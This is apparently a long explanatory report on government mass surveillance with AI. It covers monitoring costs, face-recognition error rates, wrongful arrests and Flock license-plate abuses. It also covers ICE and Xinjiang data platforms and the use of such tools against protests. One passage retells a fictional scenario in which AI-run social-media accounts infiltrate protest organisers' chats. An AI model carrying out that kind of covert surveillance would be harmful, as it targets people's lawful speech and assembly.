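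Few governments would start with every camera in the country. Monitoring Chicago's network of nearly 20,000 cameras with AI would cost about $6 million a year at Patel's rate and little more than $100,000 at the low rate, so a big city could afford it now.

### Words are cheaper than pictures

Reading what people write costs far less than watching them. Suppose each of 340 million Americans writes 10,000 characters a day, or about 2,500 tokens. Running all of it through Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would cost about $93 million a year, or 27 cents per person, not counting the charge for output tokens.

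Monitoring phone calls costs more because software has to transcribe them first. At Google's price of half a cent a minute, transcribing the 4,000 calls that the Stasi could listen to at once, around the clock for a year, would cost about $10.5 million. Having Flash-Lite read the transcripts would add about $110,000. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes David Bader, a computer scientist, as saying that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points is no longer computationally impractical. The estimated cost of processing text supports his claim for that kind of data.

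### What money can't buy

All these estimates assume that the government already has the data. OpenAI and Google employees argue in a court brief, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, that the devices and data streams for monitoring a whole population already exist. They do, but they are not all in one place. IHS Markit found that American cameras are mostly in shops and other businesses, whereas in China city surveillance is the largest category.

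Money can solve part of this problem. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes software for real-time crime centers that lets police combine immense amounts of data. According to *Reno's $21.8M Axon Deal* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, police in Reno, Nevada, have asked the city council for a multi-year, $21.8 million contract covering license plate readers, drones and AI. That is about $80 per resident, which would come to some $27 billion nationwide. This is only a rough guide because the contract includes much besides analysis, but it suggests that equipment and connections could cost as much as the AI. To connect private cameras, a city could also pay for the hardware or offer owners a discount.

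A government can't buy the cooperation of a camera owner who refuses, or footage the owner has already deleted. In a country where officials obey the law, it can't buy the authority to demand either one. Soltani wrote in *The Cost of Surveillance* that once the cost approaches zero, "outdated laws" will be the only limit left. That is already close to true of messages and phone records that a government holds or can purchase. With private cameras, a government also depends on millions of separate owners, unless it passes a law requiring them to share footage.

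## How accurate is it, and does it prevent crime?

Suppose police scan the faces of 10 million people to find 100 fugitives, and the software recognises 90 of them. If it also raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 other people, which sounds accurate, that makes about 10,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 100 is right. The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of people in a population who are what a system is looking for. Here it is only one in 100,000, so a small error rate among everyone else produces far more alerts than the fugitives do. The same effect lowers the precision of Lermen and colleagues' method for naming anonymous accounts when few of them belong to anyone on the list. With faces, the share of alerts that are right rises quickly as the false alert rate falls:

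| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 people | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 per 100,000 people | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1 per million people | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

At the first rate, officers would have to check about 112 people for each fugitive they found, and most forces would soon stop checking. At the second rate, they would check about two, which is good enough for deciding whom to ask for identification but a poor basis for an arrest. The system would still miss ten fugitives, send officers after 100 innocent people, and scan 10 million faces to find 90 fugitives. If the same crowd passed every day, there could be 36,500 false alerts a year, though many would probably involve the same lookalikes.

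### Face recognition in tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests facial recognition algorithms submitted by companies around the world. In a one-to-many search, the algorithm scores every photo in a database for similarity to the photo being searched for, and reports those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the algorithm miss more people.

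IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching travellers at borders to visa photos by more than 40% since 2025. The best results were already very good two years earlier. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people when the threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 searches.

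A false match in one search per 1,000 was hopeless in the example above, but a police watchlist is much shorter than a national database. If each comparison has a chance m of producing a false match, a search of N photos has a chance of 1 − (1 − m)^N of producing at least one, which is close to N × m when N × m is small. An algorithm that wrongly matched one search in 1,000 against 12 million photos would therefore wrongly match about one face in 1.2 million against a watchlist of 10,000. A list ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false alerts. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cautions that some algorithms don't follow this formula. Street cameras also take worse pictures than passport offices do.

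Patrick Grother of NIST writes in *Face Recognition* (2026) that a face recognition search will always succeed if the police use a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He put a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. They found him from a picture in shadow and even from a full side view.

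Grother's exceptions include twins, covered faces, injuries and children. One algorithm from 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when it searched for them ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. Very low resolution can also produce false matches. In one of his examples, a face only 32 pixels by 24 got a high score when compared with a photo of somebody else.

NIST finds that even leading algorithms generally produce more false matches for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. One algorithm's false match rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. Part of that gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 60. With another algorithm, no group's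 rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the size of these disparities depends heavily on which product a police force chooses.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even in pristine photos, so better cameras won't remove the difference. One possible cause is having too few people from a group in the training data. A police force can set its match threshold high enough for the group with the most false matches, as NIST recommends, but it will then miss more fugitives from other groups.

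### Face recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and officers nearby stop people who match. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from its use between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, citing the same annual review, reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. A later Met statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, and over 2,100 arrests in total.

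Ten false alerts in three million faces is one per 300,000. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were right. In the 10-million-person example, the same false alert rate would make only about 75% of alerts right. The Met did better because the people it was looking for were more common in its crowds. It made roughly one arrest per 3,100 faces, while the example has one fugitive per 100,000.

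Results elsewhere show how much depends on the place and the watchlist:

- In Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in a six-month pilot, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).
- In Sussex, police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all of them correct, as Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports. With so few alerts, the long-run share of false ones could still be as high as 5%.
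- At London railway stations, police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. At an earlier count, after 330,000 faces, every alert had been wrong, because Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) lists a single alert, the false one.

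None of these figures measures how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Mansfield, 2023), a study for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, estimated this by having volunteers walk past cameras running the Met's software. At one setting, the software recognised 89% of them, close to the 90% in the example.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people. The force called this statistically insignificant because the sample was small. But chance is a plausible explanation only if about half of the people scanned were black. Eight or more out of ten would then occur about 5% of the time, compared with about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were black. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce the imbalance, but that would be a systematic cause, and innocent black passers-by would still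 face most of the false alerts.

### Wrongful arrests

Most of the known harm has come from a different use, in which a detective searches a database for a face from a crime scene. Police have traditionally run these searches without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search still returns a list of faces, all of innocent people, and the investigator must rule out every one.

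Police in New Jersey wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks after such a search. Grother put a photo of Parks among 12 million others and searched with the picture of the real suspect. Five algorithms ranked Parks first, but with weak scores. When Grother searched with a genuine photo of Parks, ten algorithms ranked Parks first with high scores. With a strict score threshold, the first search would probably have returned nobody. Without one, the detective got a man who looked more like the suspect than almost anyone else in the database, which made the mistake easy to believe.

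Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. But investigators can notice a small scar that rules someone out, or check where a suspect was at the time.

Plaintiffs in several recent cases say police failed to check facial recognition matches. US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee woman, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as enough to justify an arrest without other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

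In 2024, Kentucky police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, but the policy did not prevent the arrest. Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) reports that a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, depends on whether the police had proper training.

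CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is a minimum, since it includes only known cases. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches American police have run.

### Does it reduce crime?

The case for these systems is strongest when police know who they are looking for but can't find them. By October 2025, live face recognition had led to over 1,400 arrests in London, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those people. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the last year involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. In Croydon, one arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Some of the people arrested would probably have hurt somebody else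 if they had stayed free.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, disputes that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. The Met says the cameras are making London safer and has credited them with part of a fall in the city's murder rate. Arrest counts can't establish either claim, because officers might have found some of the same people by knocking on doors, and murder rates change for many reasons. To learn whether surveillance prevents crime, researchers have to compare similar places with and without it.

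*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of ordinary cameras, which measured crime before and after installation in areas with cameras and in comparable areas without them. Crime fell by about 13% relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, at 37%. Vehicle crime, other property crime and drug crime fell, but the review found no significant effect on violent crime.

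Most of these evaluations were not randomised. Cities tend to install cameras where crime has just been unusually high, so some of the later drop would have happened anyway. Comparison areas correct for this only partly.

Camera schemes in which staff actively watched the screens prevented more crime than those that only recorded. This is the best available reason to think that AI monitoring might prevent more crime than unwatched cameras do. The evidence is indirect, though, because active schemes often also had officers ready to respond, which software doesn't provide.

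Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011) randomly chose which high-crime places in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions would get police patrols with license plate readers, and found no detectable deterrent effect (*License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*). The experiment tested a few patrol cars for short periods, so it provides little evidence about today's networks of fixed cameras or about how often plate records help detectives solve crimes.

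The evidence on face recognition is more favourable but less certain. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared trends in 268 cities as their police adopted it at different times, and reported that adoption was associated with reductions in serious violence. But cities choose when to adopt, and a department may hire detectives or change its tactics in the same year it buys face recognition. The method can't fully separate the effects of these changes.

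Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers, has said that police solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States with its technology. Schneier and Cohn (2026) object in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that Flock's data treats a police hit in its database as a solved crime. An officer may look up a plate in a case that a witness had already solved, or find the car and never charge anyone. A better measure would be how many more cases police solve with the readers than without them.

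Schneier and Cohn also write that nobody has comprehensively analysed whether police use of mass surveillance makes people safer, or whether other methods would work as well, and that police and vendors offer anecdotes instead. The claim about safety is fair for the newer systems, whose effects researchers have hardly begun to measure, but too sweeping for ordinary cameras, given the 76 evaluations. Even for cameras, a 13% fall in crime doesn't show whether better street lighting or more officers would have achieved the same for less money.

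### The NSA's phone records

The best-documented test of mass surveillance against terrorism is the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. The program began after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and recorded who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a suspicious number and traced its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and for a time went one step further. If each number had 75 contacts, three steps would reach about 420,000 numbers, almost all belonging to people with no connection to terrorism.

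The government confirmed the program in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. Officials then said it had helped in a number of terrorism cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, examined those cases in its 2014 *Report on the Telephone Records Program*. It found no instance in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, or had directly helped uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In one case the program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but the suspect was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found them anyway. Ball recounts that the only success the NSA reported to Congress involved a donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

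Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the program. They thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because phone records can also help investigators quickly rule out an American connection after an attack abroad. This is useful, but investigators can often learn the same thing by asking phone companies about particular numbers.

Congress ended the indiscriminate collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system in which the phone companies kept the records. The board later found that this system cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have. Schneier and Cohn conclude that the security agencies have never shown that mass surveillance stopped attacks they could not otherwise have prevented. The board's findings support that conclusion for phone records, but don't settle the question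 for other programs, such as the collection of foreigners' messages, which also gives analysts the content of conversations.

### Two different objections

According to Ball, most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it doesn't work. That was a reasonable objection to a phone-records program that collected far more than its analysts could use. Improvements in AI weaken the objection, because better models produce fewer false alerts and cheap software can follow up leads that nobody had time to read.

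Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when it looks for rare events. If ten people in 10 million are planning an attack, and a system detects 90% of them and raises one false alert per 100,000 people, about eleven of every twelve alerts will be false. Real systems would probably do much worse, because police have photos of fugitives but no reliable description of how a future attacker behaves.

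The second objection applies even when surveillance works. A camera that can pick a rapist out of a crowd can also pick out a strike organiser or a journalist's source, and greater accuracy makes it better at both. If the Met used a watchlist of peaceful protesters and its cameras still gave only one false alert per 300,000 faces, nearly everyone the police stopped could be a protester they were looking for.

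## What are governments already doing?

How much outsiders know about a surveillance system depends mostly on the records they can get. The best-documented system is a commercial network of license plate cameras that thousands of American police departments share, because those departments often have to release their search logs on request. Intelligence agencies release almost nothing, and much of what people write about them is inference.

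### Flock's camera network

License plate readers photograph each passing vehicle and use software to turn its plate into text. Flock Safety's cameras also record the vehicle's color, make, model and distinguishing features, along with the time and place. *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, reports that the company has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and makes over 20 billion scans a month. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) cites a roughly consistent independent count by volunteers, who had mapped over 137,000 plate readers of all makes by the end of August, more than 80% of them Flock's.

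In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chad Marlow of the ACLU calculated that this comes to about 57 scans a month for every person in America, or nearly two a day (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026). This is an average, so someone who commutes past several cameras will appear far more often, while someone who takes the train may hardly appear at all.

As each car passes, the software compares its plate with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles and alerts officers to a match. Officers can also search the stored records by plate number or description. One operator in Elk Grove, California, quoted by Flock Safety, said he or she used to look through as many as 6,000 results for the right car and now gets three. Users can set alerts for a description, so the software reports new matches without anyone watching the video.

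Police have used the description search to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media, with entries such as "person on skateboard". Flock's Condor cameras are built to watch people and can zoom in on faces automatically, according to a report Schneier relays in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*. Reporters watched one Condor camera zoom in on a woman walking her dog and another follow a man through a store's parking lot.

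Flock says its people search does not use face recognition and its plate readers do not identify who is in a car. But police can look up a plate's registered owner, so the readers still leave most drivers with little anonymity.

Police and Flock defend the network mainly by citing cases it has helped with. Officers have used it to track suspects in violent crimes, and Flock says it has helped reunite more than 2,000 missing people with their families.

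### Who can search the cameras

A police department can share its cameras with one other agency, or with all agencies within a certain distance, across the state, or across the country, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). The company says customers own the data and make these choices themselves.

The school district in Alvin, south of Houston, has eight Flock cameras. In one month, from December 2025 to early January, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches on them, according to The 74's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026), which drew on public records. Most of those officers probably had no particular interest in the district and were searching every camera they had access to.

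In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on statewide searching for 29 of their 30 cameras without telling them. More than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year, according to the City of Berkeley (2026). Another setting had opened the data to federal agencies, including the Air Force. The police chief turned off all 30 cameras, and the city council voted to end the contract.

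A Flock spokesperson told NPR that the company never opted agencies into data sharing they had not chosen. NPR later added a clarification to *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025), saying that Flock had admitted to San Diego officials that it mistakenly made their police data available to other California departments, and had blamed a miscommunication.

### Searches for protesters

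The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and for many of the protest-related searches they wrote only "protest".

Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 such searches, some corresponding to a rally against deportation raids and to one of the nationwide "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 camera networks for a Tennessee plate after a rally about immigration policy and mental health. Police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently had no plate and were looking for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

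Police also searched for members of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights organisation whose members practise civil disobedience. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches related to the group in one day, and Delaware's state police logged nine in March 2025.

Officers may have had good reasons for some of these searches. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip that somebody planned to harm protesters. Border Patrol searched seven times for a driver who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles, but it also accused him of braking in front of one, and prosecutors charged him. EFF accepts that crimes happen at protests, but in most cases officers did not name a crime when they searched.

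The protest searches are fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, but that counts only searches where the officer stated the purpose. For about 20% of all searches, or roughly 2.4 million, officers gave a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect", so nobody can check what those searches were for. The logs show that police used the network to look for people connected with protests, but not what officers did with the results or whether any agency compiled a list of everyone who attended.

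In another review of search logs, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people, including slurs, in hundreds of searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. 404 Media reports that Flock itself searched real cameras for "Star of David" and "white truck with a trump sticker", apparently to show what police should not search for.

### Officers who search for their exes

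In the clearest abuses, police officers use licence plate cameras for personal reasons. By August 2026, The Washington Post had found about 50 cases of officers using them without authorisation, many of them to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) counts more than 140 examples of abuse, but that total also includes wrongful stops and other misconduct.

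Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an officer who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's license plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, giving "investigation" as the reason every time. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) reports that authorities accused a Kentucky officer of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Lartey's *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (2026) reports that an officer in San Jose, California, looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been.

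These counts are a minimum because they include only cases that somebody noticed. Flock's audit tool alerted the police department in Savannah, Georgia, which fired six employees. The Milwaukee officer was caught only because a citizen looked up his own license plate on a public website.

Flock responded in August 2026 with changes that it says will be mandatory by 1 January. Officers will have to enter a case code before each search, and the audit software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the company also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. At 20 billion scans a month, the system would then hold about 4.7 billion scans at any moment, excluding those that police keep as evidence. More than 50 cities and agencies have cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched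 off their cameras this year.

### How immigration agencies use local cameras

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has no contract with Flock. Its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, had access to Flock's cameras during a 2025 trial. CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department said it had not realized it was sharing data with CBP, and Flock then paused its federal trials. Flock now says that federal agencies cannot run statewide or national searches.

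ICE agents can still ask local police to search camera networks for them. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that local police around the country have run searches for ICE investigations. Cooperation varies by state. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*, police in New York and Seattle will not run plates for ICE, while state troopers in Texas and Florida do so willingly. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that Florida has given immigration powers to nearly 800 wildlife officers, whose searches reached cameras on a university campus in Indiana.

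In the Alvin data, 30 agencies cited immigration 620 times, which is fewer than one search in 1,000. Officers ran those searches when they were already looking for something, but with the hot lists, the software checks every car that passes. The FBI distributes lists of wanted vehicles to local police, and one list, "Immigration Violator", contains only entries from ICE. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that a local agency subscribes to it through a drop-down menu. When a listed car passes a camera, the alert goes to the local police, who may stop the car or call ICE. Police in Sparks, Nevada, subscribed even though their public website lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

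Federal agencies also have their own license plate readers. According to the ACLU of Maine, Border Patrol has readers along highways as far from the southern border as Illinois and Michigan, and can use a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. 404 Media has reported that the federal government built a large database of plate records through a program against drug trafficking, and that cities had to contribute data.

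### Buying data instead of demanding it

US agencies buy personal data from brokers, who get some of it from advertising marketplaces. Many phone apps and websites pass users' locations and browsing data to these marketplaces. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* names the Defense Department as one buyer and cites a letter from Senator Ron Wyden that lists the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection.

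The FBI's position on buying commercial data has changed. Christopher Wray, then its director, told senators in 2023 that to his knowledge the bureau was no longer buying location data from internet advertising. His successor, Kash Patel, told senators in 2026 that the FBI does buy commercially available information, and that doing so is lawful and has produced valuable intelligence.

According to a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US agencies treat data they buy as publicly available and so believe they need no warrant to acquire and analyse it. The report acknowledged that such data can reveal intimate details and "can be misused to pry into private lives". Intelligence officials have a practical reason to want it, because government task forces have warned for decades that American agencies would fall behind if they ignored open sources about foreign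 adversaries.

Government purchases of commercial data are well documented, but the use of language models to analyse that data is less so. The best public evidence of it is a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to The New York Times, Anthropic refused a request to let its models be used on bulk commercial data about Americans. The request is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to do this, but it doesn't establish that any agency already has a working system.

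### Face recognition and data platforms for deportation

US immigration officers carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone's face in the street, and the app compares it with government photo databases to identify the person. A Homeland Security document that became public in late 2025 states that people cannot refuse the scan and that the department keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

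Another app, ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, helps ICE decide where to go. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) cites 404 Media's description of the app, which maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each one and scores how likely the person's current address is to be correct. Officers can therefore pick a neighbourhood and find targets there, rather than starting with a name as they would in a traditional search for a fugitive.

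In early 2025, news outlets reported that the State Department was using an AI-assisted program called "Catch and Revoke" to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. Such a review would cover a whole group of people, most of whom nobody suspected of anything. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, writes that software from Palantir and Babel Street treats criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious activity. This is an advocate's allegation, which is weaker evidence than a search log or a procurement record would be.

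The Department of Homeland Security has said that it uses surveillance technology legally, to identify and catch people involved in crime or immigration violations.

Such platforms become more powerful when agencies combine their records. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with each other, saying this would prevent waste, fraud and abuse. The next month, the IRS agreed to give ICE the addresses of certain people it wanted to deport, and opponents challenged the agreement in court. The government also connected Social Security records to SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check the citizenship of their registered voters in bulk.

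Linking these records doesn't require advanced AI, because they share Social Security numbers or other identifiers. But it removes one of the main remaining limits on what data AI can combine.

### China

Chinese police have spent two decades building camera networks, first in cities under a program called Skynet and later in villages under Sharp Eyes. In 2015 the government planned to cover all key public areas by 2020 and connect the cameras. The plan doesn't show how many cameras work or whether police in one city can search another city's footage, but foreign writers often describe its goal as if it had been met.

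China's best-documented system for singling out people from a whole population is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform gathered data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. It flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or rarely talking to neighbours, and sent officers to investigate them.

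Leaked government documents show that during one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. China said its measures were necessary against terrorism and extremism.

The evidence is several years old, and many of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple enough to run without modern AI. The harm came from connecting the records and from having enough officers to act on every alert. Sania and colleagues include the platform among their six cases, alongside Flock's network and Britain's face recognition vans. They argue that authoritarian practices can occur in democracies too, but caution that they are comparing how the systems work, not how much harm they do.

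Evidence on language models in China is newer and more limited. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples of sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, which somebody had prepared for a language model to sort. The data referred to "public opinion work", a term the Chinese state uses for censorship and propaganda, but did not show who built the system. That October, OpenAI reported banning users who appeared linked to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI could see the request but not whether anyone built the tool. The procurement records for video search mentioned earlier also show only what officials want to buy.

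Much of China's "social credit" system concerns whether companies follow regulations, though it is often mistaken for mass surveillance by AI. Sania and colleagues describe it as gathering large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring", but China has no single national score that tracks each citizen's behaviour, as Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute, explained in 2022. The system's best-known penalty for individuals is a ban on buying plane and high-speed train tickets, which applies to people on a court blacklist for failing to obey judgments, usually by not paying debts. Some cities have tried out points for citizens, but these schemes often relied on officials recording deeds by hand. The blacklists can be unfair, but they depend on court records rather than cameras, so China's police platforms are a much better example of mass surveillance.

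### British intelligence

In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an attempt to find out how British intelligence agencies use AI. It concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. The software can "likely" analyse people's attitudes, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out intelligence targets.

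In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that they were using AI for tasks from summarising material to finding key information "in a sea of data". British public spending is consistent with this. In July 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund a further £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's cloud business would host data for Britain's intelligence agencies.

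Privacy International could not establish how many people the analysis covers, how often it is wrong, or whether officials use it mainly on existing suspects. It had to piece its account together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. A government that buys computing power and hires data scientists is probably doing some of the things on the group's list, but this evidence would look much the same whether AI was reading the messages of 500 suspects or 50 million people.

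### From looking up suspects to scanning populations

All these systems collect data about people nobody suspects of anything. They differ in whether the software then analyzes everyone's data, and in whether it looks for particular people or for anyone who fits a description.

| System | Whom the software checks | What it looks for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock hot lists | every passing driver | listed vehicles | FBI manual, police records |
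| Flock description search | everyone on the cameras searched | a car or person of a certain appearance | search logs |
| Live face recognition in London | every passer-by in view | people on a watchlist | police statistics |
| "Catch and Revoke" | student visa holders | opinions | press reports |
| Xinjiang police platform | the population of a region | behaviour that officials call suspicious | app code, leaked documents |
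| British intelligence | unknown | possibly attitudes, relationships and movements | official statements, procurement notices |

American and British police already scan whole crowds and streams of traffic, but mostly to find people or vehicles that someone has put on a list. The Xinjiang platform went much further because it also generated the list. It could flag people for ordinary behaviour, even if no officer had suspected them before.

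The United States has come closest to this with foreigners, through the reported review of students' posts. Flock's description search is also a step towards it. When the Tempe officers searched for any red vehicle on the day of a protest, they had no name or plate number, and the system could return cars belonging to people they had never heard of.

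## What power does this give a government over its citizens?

Information about citizens gives a government power if it can act on what it learns. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) argues that AI surveillance and policing help dictators stay in office and can also push democracies towards authoritarian rule. A government can use them to stop protests early, choose which lawbreakers to punish and scare people out of lawful activity, all with fewer officials. Researchers have tried to measure the effects on protest and lawful activity, but there is much less evidence about selective punishment or whether governments need fewer officials.

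### Stopping a protest before it grows

Most protests begin with a few people who agree on a time and place and persuade others to come. The police can't arrest 50,000 people in the street, but a week earlier they might have stopped the protest by visiting ten organizers. Tools that search messages and map contacts make those organizers easier to find. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that a powerful AI reading billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow", according to The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance*.

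Ball describes a fictional scenario in which residents of an American city are organising a protest against immigration raids. The FBI runs hundreds of AI-controlled social media accounts, each with months of ordinary posts behind it. The accounts join the Signal and Telegram groups where people plan the protest, so the FBI learns when and where it will start. Software matches usernames to real names, and police load the organisers' faces into recognition systems before anyone leaves home. Ball says that all the technology for this exists. Russia already has a narrower system called Oculus. According to research that Hussain cites, it automatically detects forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it.

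The best evidence that such tools reduce unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government purchase contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make face recognition. One police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

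The team first found that police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next three months.

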